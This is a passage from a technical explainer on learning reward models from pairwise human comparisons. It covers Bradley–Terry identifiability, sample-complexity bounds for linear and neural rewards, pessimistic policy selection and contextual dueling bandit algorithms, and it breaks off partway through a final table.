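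Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. When the correlation is imperfect, the smallest eigenvalue is small but not zero, so the weights are identifiable in principle but may take a great many comparisons to estimate precisely. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn how simulated travellers weigh different values when choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's, and report that correlations between the values complicate the task.

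### The neural function and its weights

Comparisons can determine the differences in a neural reward between connected options, just as they can for separate scores, but they can't determine the weights that produce the reward. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Verma and colleagues' network has two hidden layers of 50 units, which allows about 9 × 10¹²⁸ such rearrangements. Doubling all the weights leading into a ReLU unit and halving those leading out of it also leaves the output unchanged.

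None of this affects predictions, but it means that an individual weight can't be read as a measure of what people value. With a linear head on frozen features, however, the features stay fixed, so the weights are identifiable under the same condition on Σ as any other linear weights. That condition can be hard to meet, since 4,000 comparisons can cover at most 4,000 of the 4,096 dimensions in the internal representation of some language models.

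The function itself is also less constrained than a linear one. In the example above, with l for length and p for politeness, every reward that fits the data perfectly has the form

$$r(l, p) = l + p + g(l - p),$$

because l − p is the same for both answers in every collected pair and g therefore cancels. (This holds if the data cover the range of lengths well enough to establish the l + p part.) For a linear reward, g must be a multiple of l − p, so only one number is missing, and one new kind of pair supplies it. The true value is g(u) = −2u. For a neural reward, g can be any curve, and each new kind of pair reveals the difference between two of its points. The trained network will fill in the rest of the curve somehow, usually smoothly, but the comparisons don't say how.

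Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that enlarging a class of rewards can never improve the worst-case coverage a dataset provides for it. If the data determine rewards poorly within the linear class, they do at least as poorly within any larger class that contains it.

The linear reward needs fewer kinds of comparisons only because it assumes more about people's preferences. If people liked politeness up to a point and then found it cloying, one new kind of pair would still determine the linear weights, but those weights would be wrong. In the squared-reward example from the previous section, the linear weights are all zero, even though unlimited data identify them perfectly.

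### When does a single score fit at all?

So far the Bradley–Terry model itself has been correct. Pukdee and colleagues start instead from the data, without assuming that any reward exists. Fix a context and let P(y, y′) be the share of records in which y won and y′ lost. The probability that people prefer y when they compare it with y′ is then

$$\omega(y \succ y') = \frac{P(y, y')}{P(y, y') + P(y', y)}.$$

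They show that a Bradley–Terry reward reproduces all these probabilities if and only if there is a positive function h such that

$$\frac{P(y, y')}{P(y', y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair in the data. The left side is the odds that y beats y′. Under Bradley–Terry these odds are $e^{r(y) - r(y')}$, so h = eʳ works, and if such an h exists we can take r = log h. For the chain of odds in the first section (3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 6 to 1), h can be 6, 2 and 1. If A and C instead won equally often against each other, no h would fit. Xing states the same condition in terms of loops: the log-odds must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

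One way of producing data guarantees that the condition holds. Suppose that, in each context, one process generates the winners with probabilities p₊(y), and another independently generates the losers with probabilities p₋(y). Then

$$\frac{P(y, y')}{P(y', y)} = \frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)},$$

which has the required form, with

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}.$$

Suppose a certain joke makes up 30% of winners and 10% of losers, and a plain reply makes up 20% of winners and 40% of losers. The joke's reward is log 3 and the plain reply's is log 0.5, so the odds that the joke beats the plain reply are 6 to 1.

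Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can arrange this independence by using one generator for good answers and another for bad ones. The Bradley–Terry model will then fit, but the reward measures only how much more often an answer comes from the good generator than from the bad one. Whether that matches anybody's preferences depends on how the developers built the generators.

The theorem also has a converse. If a Bradley–Terry reward r fits the preference probabilities, some independent pair of processes would produce the same probabilities. One such pair draws losers from any distribution μ that covers all the answers, and winners from μ reweighted by eʳ. The resulting reward is r plus a constant for each context, which comes from normalizing the winners' distribution and cancels in every comparison.

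The converse doesn't require the actual data to have independent winners and losers. Ordinary annotation usually breaks independence, if only because the same answer can't be both winner and loser in a pair, yet Bradley–Terry may still fit. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence, such as when winners are made by editing the losers, as a sign that the model may be wrong, but it isn't proof. For example, if each answer appears in only one pair, the comparisons form no loops, and scores can match any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

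### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Developers will often fit a Bradley–Terry reward to data that no reward can match. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then approaches the closest available model in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true choice probability ω and a predicted probability p, this is

$$D(\omega \,\|\, p) = \omega\log\frac{\omega}{p} + (1 - \omega)\log\frac{1 - \omega}{1 - p},$$

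which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

The proof groups the records by pair. Among the records that compare y with y′, y wins a share ω of the time, so the average loss is

$$-\omega\log p - (1 - \omega)\log(1 - p) = H(\omega) + D(\omega \,\|\, p).$$

Here H(ω) = −ω log ω − (1 − ω) log(1 − ω) measures the randomness in the choices. Because H doesn't depend on the reward, minimizing the total loss is the same as minimizing the average of D, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

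Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, and the data contain the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, with an average divergence of 0.11. Now suppose people have the same preferences, but the data leave out the comparison of C with A. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit the remaining pairs perfectly, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time, when they actually do so 27% of the time.

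Linear and neural rewards have different closest models. Let p* be the probabilities from the best reward of any form, and p_θ those from a linear reward. Averaging over the compared pairs,

$$\mathbb{E}\,D(\omega \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,D(\omega \,\|\, p^*) + \mathbb{E}\,D(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

provided that the best reward is finite. The identity holds because the errors ω − p*, multiplied by the differences of any reward function, average to zero. If they didn't, changing the best reward slightly in that function's direction would improve the fit.

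The first term is the error from giving each option a single score, which no network can remove. The second term comes from the features, and a large enough network can eliminate it if training succeeds. In the cycle above, all the error is in the first term, so linear and neural rewards are equally bad. For the squared reward on raw features, where Bradley–Terry holds exactly, all the error is in the second term.

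The best-fitting model can even reverse a ranking that is clear from the choices. In an example from Xing, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, with all three pairs equally common. A wins most comparisons with B and with C, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

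Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with 16 options and a two-layer network. They added cycles to the preferences without changing the closest Bradley–Terry reward. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the reward fell from about 0.25 to 0.10 without cycles and to 0.07 with them. The average error in the choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without cycles, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points with them. With more data, the network approached the closest Bradley–Terry reward, but that reward couldn't represent the cyclic preferences.

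The size of the error depends on how far real preferences depart from a single score. Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 votes on pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score per chatbot was correct. A share this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But after correcting for noise, the best single-score model lost only about 0.0013 bits per comparison (a fair coin toss carries one bit). The votes also mix many prompts and people, which can create cycles by itself. The test didn't examine individual answers, for which the loss could be larger.

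### Reward, attention and defaults

A good fit doesn't guarantee that the scores measure what people value. Xing distinguishes the choices people make from those they would make after considering everything relevant. In the paper's model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

$$\ell_{AB} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,\big(R(A) - R(B)\big).$$

R is the reward after full consideration. The multiplier β, which can't be negative, measures how much of the difference people notice, and the default η stands for influences such as the order of the answers or their formatting.

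Suppose 55% of annotators prefer one medical answer to another, so the log-odds of preferring it are about 0.2. The two answers may be about equally good, with a reward difference of 0.2 and fully attentive annotators (β = 1). Or one may contain a dangerous error that few annotators notice, with a reward difference of 4 and β = 0.05. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same small reward difference in both cases.

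Xing proves that choice data alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Pick any rewards at all and any attention levels, then set each default to

$$\eta_{AB} = \ell_{AB} - \beta_{AB}\,\big(R(A) - R(B)\big),$$

and the model reproduces the data exactly. If 73% of people choose A, perhaps A is better by 1 and people pay full attention. It is just as consistent with the data that B is better by 2, that people notice half of the difference and that a default of 2 favours A. A larger network doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same choices.

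The proof is short because it allows a separate default for every pair, which can be adjusted to absorb any mismatch. It is therefore most useful for showing which restrictions would help. If there are no defaults and people pay at least some attention to every pair, the majority always favours the better option, but we still don't know how much better that option is. In the example where the Bradley–Terry fit ranked B above A, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with uneven attention would produce the same choices, and the majorities rank all three options correctly. If attention is also equal across pairs, Bradley–Terry fits and recovers the true rewards up to a constant and a scale factor.

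Experiments can remove some defaults. If annotators tend to pick whichever answer appears first, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds cancels the effect. A default that depends on the answers themselves, such as a liking for a confident tone, is harder to remove. It adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, so it creates no cycles and becomes part of the learned reward.

Low attention increases the number of labels we need, even when we know how low it is. Suppose there are no defaults and we want to tell which of two medical answers is better with at most a 5% chance of error. If the reward difference is 4, Xing's lower bound requires at least 82 independent labels when β = 0.05, compared with at least one under full attention.

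### How strong is the preference?

Other measurements, such as response times, can supply information that choices lack. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew how much closer one bar was in every trial. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of this difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This supports using response times to measure visible differences, but it doesn't show that they can reveal hidden ones, since a person who overlooks an error may also answer quickly.

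Kaufmann and colleagues developed ResponseRank to learn from such signals. Because some annotators are faster than others, it ranks comparisons by strength only within groups where the signal means roughly the same thing, such as comparisons made by one annotator. It then trains the reward so that stronger preferences tend to have larger reward differences.

For two comparisons with reward differences d₁ and d₂, the first of which appears stronger, the method maximizes

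$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1} + e^{d_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2} + 1}.$$

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with no difference, which every real preference should exceed. This probability is 0.46 if the differences are 2 and 0.5, and 0.14 if they are swapped. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

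ResponseRank's results depended heavily on the signal it used. The team trained language-model rewards on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Bradley–Terry scored 52.6%. ResponseRank scored 55.6% using agreement among the four annotators, and 53.2% using the annotators' own statements of how strong their preferences were, though the second gain over Bradley–Terry could easily be chance. With response times it scored 47.2%, about the same as with random rankings. The team suggests that the recorded times included other work, such as writing justifications.

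The agreement signal used all four annotations while the Bradley–Terry baseline used only one, but the extra information alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When the team gave Bradley–Terry the agreement scores as target probabilities, it improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the range of chance.

Strength rankings leave some of the ambiguities described above. They can show that a preference between two poems is stronger than one between two programs, but not whether the poems are better than the programs, because each context's constant cancels within its own comparison. Strength rankings are also affected by what annotators overlook. If annotators agree quickly on a fluent answer because none of them has noticed its error, ResponseRank will learn a strong preference for the wrong answer.

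## How many comparisons does a linear reward need?

Unlimited comparisons determine the weights of a linear reward as long as the compared options differ in every direction of the feature space. With a finite dataset, the estimated weights have an error whose size depends on the number of features, the number of comparisons, how lopsided the choices are, and which pairs people compared.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound on this error. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For a language model, these would usually be frozen features from the pre-trained network. After n comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ and the true weights θ* satisfy

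$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the chance of failure we are willing to accept, C is a fixed number that does not depend on the problem, and γ is the smallest slope of the link function. Σ is the matrix from the previous section, the average product of the feature differences, now computed from the n pairs in the data.

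The subscript Σ means that the error is not the ordinary distance between two lists of weights. For an error v, the norm is

$$\|v\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (v^\top x_i)^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the feature difference in comparison i. Each term $v^\top x_i$ is the error in one predicted reward difference, so the norm is the typical error in reward differences over the pairs in the data. In the example where longer answers were always more polite, the true weights were (−1, 3) and a learner would probably settle near (1, 1). The ordinary distance between the two is 2.8, but their distance in this norm is zero. When Σ has a zero eigenvalue, as it does there, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ and a matching term to the bound.

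### Where the bound comes from

The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in its gradient. The second derivative of the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\theta^\top x_i)\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. No slope is below γ, so the loss curves upwards at least as fast as γΣ. Write Δ for the estimate minus the true weights. Since the estimate minimizes the loss, its loss is no higher than that of the true weights, which is possible only if the gradient at the true weights offsets the curvature:

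$$\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; -\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top\Delta \;\le\; \|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma.$$

With unlimited data, the gradient at the true weights would be zero. With n comparisons it is an average of n independent errors, one for each choice. If $p_i$ is the true probability in comparison i, its expected squared size is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i \;\le\; \frac{d}{4n},$$

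because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 and the terms $x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i$ add up to nd. This is where the number of features enters. A standard inequality for random sums supplies the log(1/δ), and dividing both sides by ‖Δ‖ gives the result.

To halve the error, we need four times as many comparisons. With δ at 5%, going from 10 features to 4,096 takes (4,096 + 3)/(10 + 3), or about 315, times as many for the same bound. Greater certainty requires relatively few extra comparisons. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% raises n by 30% with 10 features and by 0.1% with 4,096.

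Classical large-sample theory gives an actual number of comparisons, which the bound doesn't because its proof leaves C unspecified. If the slope is s in every comparison, the squared error in the Σ norm averages about d/(sn). For pairs of nearly equal options, s is 0.25. A typical error of 0.1 in the reward difference shifts a predicted probability near one half by 2.5 percentage points. Reaching that accuracy takes about 4,000 comparisons with 10 features and 1.6 million with 4,096.

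Annotators often rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, OpenAI split each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this works, with an error of the same order in d and n. They also show that fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives an estimate with smaller variance in large samples, because the pairs from one ranking are not independent.

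### The slope hidden in the constant

The slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of z is

$$\sigma'(z) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}}.$$

It is 0.25 at zero and falls quickly on both sides. If reward differences can be as large as 2, the smallest slope γ is about 0.105. If they can be as large as 10, it is about 0.000045. When no feature vector is longer than L and no list of weights is longer than B, the differences can reach 2LB. (The lemma in the paper's main text has LB in this place, but the proof in the appendix requires 2LB.)

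A small slope matters because the learner has to infer rewards from choices. Raising a reward difference from 1 to 2 raises the probability of choosing the higher-reward option from 73% to 88%, a change that a hundred comparisons will usually reveal. Raising the difference from 9 to 10 makes choices of the lower-reward option rarer, from about one in 8,100 to one in 22,000. A hundred comparisons would most likely include no such choice in either case.

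Because γ is squared in the required n, allowing differences of 10 instead of 2 multiplies n by about 5.3 million. Much of this increase comes from worst-case assumptions in the proof. The proof applies the smallest slope to every comparison, even if few pairs have a slope that small. It also assumes as much noise as in an even choice, although the variance p(1 − p) shrinks along with the slope and equals it in the logistic model. The large-sample formula contains the slope only to the first power. With 10 features and a target error of 0.1, it gives about 9,500 comparisons if every difference is 2 and 22 million if every difference is 10.

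An increase of 2,300 times is still large, so lopsided pairs are a poor way to measure rewards. A pair that splits people evenly gives the most information for feature differences of the same size. Many theoretical papers keep the slope large by assumption. For instance, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, so the slope never falls below 0.197.

### How a good estimate leads to a bad choice

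Developers usually want a reward function so they can pick options with a high reward. The greedy policy picks the option with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which this policy has an expected loss of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one, even though the error in the Σ norm shrinks towards zero.

The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The data contain n − 1 comparisons of options 1 and 2, and one comparison of options 2 and 3. Option 3 is better than option 2, but option 2 has a 27% chance of winning their one comparison. The last column gives the estimates for large n when option 2 wins.

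| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The many comparisons of options 1 and 2 determine the second weight precisely, because those options differ only in the second feature. The first weight depends on one choice. After the upset, its estimate is the largest value the limits on the weights allow, about 1.36 instead of −1. The greedy policy then picks option 1 and loses 1.0 compared with option 4. Since upsets happen 27% of the time, the expected loss is about 0.27 in large samples.

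This mistake adds little to the error in the Σ norm because only one comparison in n involves the first feature. With 10,000 comparisons, an error of 2.36 in that weight contributes just 0.024. The reward differences are accurate for nearly all the pairs in the data, but the greedy policy makes comparisons that the data hardly cover.

Pessimism solves the problem by scoring each policy on the lowest reward that is consistent with the data. The learner considers all the weights within the error bound f of the estimate, and gives a policy π the score

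$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi - v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi$ holds the average features of the options the policy picks, and v is a reference point, such as the features of a common option. The second term is a penalty for moving away from v in directions that the comparisons cover poorly.

If option 3 is the reference point, its score is exactly zero. As long as the true weights lie within the error bound, the scores of options 1 and 2 cannot exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1.0, so the learner never picks them. It picks option 3, with a loss of 0.1, until the margin of error on the second weight falls below the estimate of about 0.1. After that, it picks option 4, with zero loss.

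The general proof splits the loss into the error in the best policy's score, the difference between the scores of the best and the chosen policy, and the error in the chosen policy's score. The chosen policy has the highest score, so the middle part can't add to the loss. Pessimistic scores are underestimates, so the last part can't either. What remains is the amount by which the learner underestimates the best policy π*:

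$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 2f\,\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The data therefore need to cover only the difference between the best policy and the reference point, not every direction. In the example they do so even though nobody compared option 4 with anything, because options 4 and 3 differ in the same way as options 1 and 2, which people compared n − 1 times. Zhu and colleagues show that when the coverage factor $\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is at most Λ, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than order Λ√(d/n), so pessimism is optimal up to a constant. If the comparisons don't cover the best policy, a pessimistic learner probably won't choose it.

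For a neural reward, developers usually can't compute this penalty. Instead, they often penalize the language model for moving away from its original behaviour during training, and Zhu and colleagues regard their result as a theoretical reason for doing so. The two penalties have a similar effect if the original model's answers resemble the ones that people compared. The paper's proof doesn't cover this substitute, and its extension to non-linear rewards has an error term that more data cannot remove.

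### Predicting choices and recovering weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, reach much less encouraging conclusions about the same kind of reward. They consider nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and pairs that come from an arbitrary process. The learner's goal is either to predict which option in a new pair has the higher true reward or to recover the weights themselves to within an ordinary distance ε.

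Without noise, each choice places the weights on one side of a plane, so predicting choices becomes the problem of separating two classes with a plane. With d features, the learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons to predict all but a share ε of new choices with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever process supplies the pairs. For 10 features, an error rate of 1% and δ at 5%, that is about 1,300 comparisons times a constant.

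When choices are noisy, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially in 1/ε. The proof uses a process that keeps presenting the same pair of nearly equal options. For ε = 0.1, people might choose the better option 50.0045% of the time, and identifying it would take hundreds of millions of choices. This result covers both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

The difficulty arises because Ge and colleagues count naming the wrong option as a full error, however close the two options are. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward difference in this example is only 0.00018, so a learner that treats the options as equal makes almost no error in Zhu and colleagues' norm. The two results are therefore compatible. Ge and colleagues also prove that the number of comparisons needed is at most polynomial in d and 1/ε when the features are spread out so that near-ties are rare, although the polynomial's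 degree may be high.

Recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. Suppose that in every pair, one restaurant has both better food and lower prices. Any positive weights predict that the diner will choose that restaurant, so even unlimited choices don't reveal how much the diner cares about price.

Bradley–Terry noise makes this task easier. Suppose the better restaurant leads by 0.5 on quality and 0.1 on cheapness. The diner picks it 60% of the time with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 54% of the time with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. How often the diner makes mistakes therefore gives information about the weights, provided that the link function is correct. Pairs with different combinations of leads can then determine both weights.

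How well they do so depends on the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If it is at least c, then

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_\Sigma,$$

so Zhu and colleagues' bound also limits the ordinary distance. With c = 0.01, the guaranteed error in the weights is ten times the error in the Σ norm, and reaching the same accuracy takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Ge and colleagues' impossible case avoids this guarantee because it has no Bradley–Terry noise.

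A learner that can choose its questions doesn't need someone else to supply suitable pairs. Much like Shi and Knox's method, Ge and colleagues' method for noise-free choices roughly halves the range of possible weights with each question, but it searches along one axis at a time. If each question halves the range exactly, recovering 10 weights to within 0.01 takes about 70 questions, and recovering 4,096 takes about 49,000.

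When choices are noisy, the method asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. Ge and colleagues prove that the total number of comparisons is still polynomial under Bradley–Terry, and describe it as much better than the passive bound, but their formula doesn't support that comparison. Each question needs on the order of 1/(p − ½)² repetitions, where p is the choice probability at a reward difference of ε/√(d − 1). For the logistic function this is about 16(d − 1)/ε², or 1.4 million repetitions of each of the 70 questions. If the pairs instead arrive at random, with independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the large-sample formula gives about 2.4 million comparisons in total. So choosing the questions this way has the advantage of working without well-spread data, but it doesn't always need fewer answers.

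The method also requires options with exactly the features the search specifies. A designer can invent a car journey with a given time and cost, but nobody has a simple way to write an answer that produces 4,096 chosen numbers inside a language model, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Zhu and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of choosing the available pair whose feature difference is least covered by past comparisons.

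### Linear dueling bandits

In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner also chooses the pairs, but people receive the options it compares. Most algorithms for linear rewards measure the uncertainty about a pair by

$$u(x, y) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|_{V^{-1}}, \qquad V = \sum_s \big(\phi(x_s) - \phi(y_s)\big)\big(\phi(x_s) - \phi(y_s)\big)^\top,$$

which is large when earlier comparisons say little about the difference between x and y. A pessimistic learner with a fixed dataset avoids such options. A bandit learner has a reason to try them, because the result improves its later choices.

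Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, gives two algorithms for Bradley–Terry choices. One of them, MaxInP, starts with random comparisons. In each later round it refits the weights, keeps the options that might still be the best, and compares the pair of remaining options with the largest u. Its average regret over T rounds is at most of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

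The second algorithm, Sta'D, works in stages with increasingly strict limits on uncertainty. It drops options that are clearly worse than another and keeps separate data for each stage. Because the data are separate, its margin of error has to hold only for pairs among the K options on offer, not for every possible direction. This lowers the bound to order √(dT log K). Both bounds are also proportional to 1/κ, where κ is again a smallest slope.

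Saha also proves that every learner has a worst-case regret of at least order √(dT) once T is at least d². The proof turns any dueling learner into a learner for ordinary linear bandits, where each action returns a numerical reward. The new learner plays the dueling learner's two chosen options in successive rounds, and the option with the higher reward counts as the winner of the comparison. With suitably distributed reward noise, these outcomes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A dueling learner with lower regret would therefore violate a known lower bound for ordinary linear bandits.

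With 4,096 features and leaving out constants, the upper bound d√T is smaller than T only after about 17 million rounds, while the bound √(dT) is smaller than T after 4,096. But the second bound also includes the initial random period. If the true weights have length 1, κ can be as low as 0.018, and the theorem for Sta'D then requires this period to exceed 160 billion rounds even with 10 features. Saha's simulations with 10 features ran for only 1,500 rounds, too few to meet this requirement, but both algorithms still had lower regret than the older methods.

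Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier introduced CoLSTIM in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*. To choose its first option, CoLSTIM imitates the people whose choices it observes by adding random noise to each option's estimated reward, with more noise for uncertain options, and taking the highest total. The second option, chosen as the strongest challenger to the first, has the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus proportional to u.

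The paper's abstract gives CoLSTIM a regret of order √(dT), but the general theorem proves only d√T. The lower rate also requires the smallest eigenvalue of V to grow fast enough. A staged version, Sup-CoLSTIM, achieves √(dT log K) without that condition. The paper's simulations omit Sup-CoLSTIM because staged methods tend to perform poorly in simulations. With 50 options and 10 features, CoLSTIM had the lowest regret and MaxInP did only slightly better than random choice. This may understate what MaxInP can do, because Saha hadn't reported its settings and the researchers had to choose their own.

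| Algorithm | Regret over T rounds, ignoring logarithms of T | How it handles uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | d√T | Compares the most uncertain pair of promising options |
| Sta'D | √(dT log K) | Eliminates options in stages |
| CoLSTIM | d√T, or √(dT) under an eigenvalue condition | Adds random noise, then picks a strong challenger |
| Sup-CoLSTIM | √(dT log K) | Combines CoLSTIM with stages |
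| VACDB | d√(Σσₜ²) + d | Gives clear choices smaller margins of error |

If the number of options K grows exponentially with d, then log K is proportional to d, and the rate √(dT log K) matches d√T. Bengs and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d√T for features that can each take any value between −1 and 1. The bound holds even for weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options compared.

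*Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduces VACDB, the last algorithm in the table. The algorithm's regret bound depends on the variance of each choice, σₜ² = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.0475 when people prefer one option 95% of the time. VACDB estimates this variance from the data and uses it to decide when to eliminate an option. It uses a small penalty on the weights instead of the initial random period. If choices had no randomness, the regret would be of order d, since the learner would only have to explore each direction once.

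That limit can't be reached under Bradley–Terry with bounded rewards. For the logistic function, the variance of a choice equals the slope at the same reward difference, so the variance can never be below κ. Since the leading term is also proportional to 1/κ, it is at least of order d√(T/κ), which increases as rewards spread out and choices become clearer. The bound still improves on one proportional to d√T/κ, but it doesn't show that clearer choices make the problem easier.

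The simulations by Di and colleagues support this. With 5 features, 32 options and 4,000 rounds, VACDB had lower average regret than MaxInP and CoLSTIM after the team tuned the margin of error for each algorithm. When they multiplied the true weights by up to 4, which made choices clearer, VACDB's regret fell, even though the same mistake then added more regret. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* extends the variance-aware approach to neural rewards.

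## How many more comparisons does a neural reward need?

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the given features, halving the squared error of a linear reward takes twice as many comparisons. A neural reward doesn't need that assumption, but the number of comparisons it needs depends on what we assume instead. If we assume only that the reward is a smooth function of 10 inputs, with limited slopes and curvature, halving the squared error takes about 11 times as many comparisons at the best possible rate, and 128 times as many under a published bound for neural rewards.

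### Two sources of error

The published bound comes from Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They fit a network to n comparisons by maximum likelihood. Let ℓ(r) be the average log-likelihood of a reward r on unlimited data and ℓ̂(r) its average on the n comparisons. If F is the set of rewards the network can represent, the fitted reward r̂ and the true reward r* satisfy

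$$\ell(r^*) - \ell(\hat r) \;\le\; 2\sup_{r\in F}\big|\ell(r) - \hat\ell(r)\big| \;+\; \inf_{r\in F}\big[\ell(r^*) - \ell(r)\big].$$

The last term is the approximation error, which is how far the best reward in F is from the true one. The term before it is the stochastic error, which arises because a network can fit random variation in the sample. A larger network reduces the approximation error but increases the stochastic error.

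Luo, Ge and colleagues show this tradeoff in a simulation with 10 inputs and two options. They drew hidden weights w at random and set one option's reward to 2 sin(4w·φ), where φ holds the sines of the inputs, and the other's to the negative of that. They trained networks of width 4 to 4,096 and depth 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, repeating each setting 50 times. As the networks grew, the reward lost by picking the wrong option first fell and then rose. Many sizes in between did almost equally well, so the size needn't be exact.

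The simulation doesn't test how the error falls with more data, because every network had the same number of comparisons. Neither the simulation nor the appendix, which tries two other wave-like functions, includes a linear reward for comparison. A linear reward would have done badly because, for typical weights, the quantity inside the sine varies by about 3 radians around its average, so the reward rises and falls repeatedly and has almost no overall slope.

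### The curse of dimensionality

The theorem describes smoothness by a number β, which is roughly the number of derivatives of the reward that are bounded. With β = 2, both the slopes and the curvature are limited. For d inputs, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\|\hat r - r^*\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}.$$

The left side is the squared error in the reward, summed over the options and averaged over contexts, after shifting the rewards to add up to zero in each context.

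The number λ measures how well the comparisons link the options, and is zero if the options fall into groups with no comparisons between them. With 10 restaurants, λ is 0.22 if people compare every pair equally often and 0.11 if they compare one restaurant with each of the others. If they compare each restaurant only with the next in a chain, λ is 0.011 and the bound is 20 times larger than with all pairs. The theorem therefore suits a short list of options that recurs in every context, but is of little use for chatbot answers, most of which appear in a single comparison.

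With d = 10 and β = 2, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the bound takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many comparisons. For ordinary regression on noisy numerical scores, the best possible exponent for the same class of functions is −2/7, so halving the squared error takes 2^(7/2), or about 11, times as much data.

The factor of 11 comes from dividing the input space into boxes with sides of length h and fitting a linear function in each. Because the curvature is limited, the fit in each box has an error of order h², so the squared error is of order h⁴. Halving the squared error requires sides 16% shorter, which multiplies the number of boxes in 10 dimensions by 5.7. Each box also needs twice as many comparisons to halve the effect of noise, so the total number of comparisons rises by a factor of 5.7 × 2, or about 11.

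This growth in the number of boxes is the curse of dimensionality. The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must increase to halve the squared error when β = 2.

| Number of inputs | Correct linear reward | Smooth reward, best possible rate | Smooth reward, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
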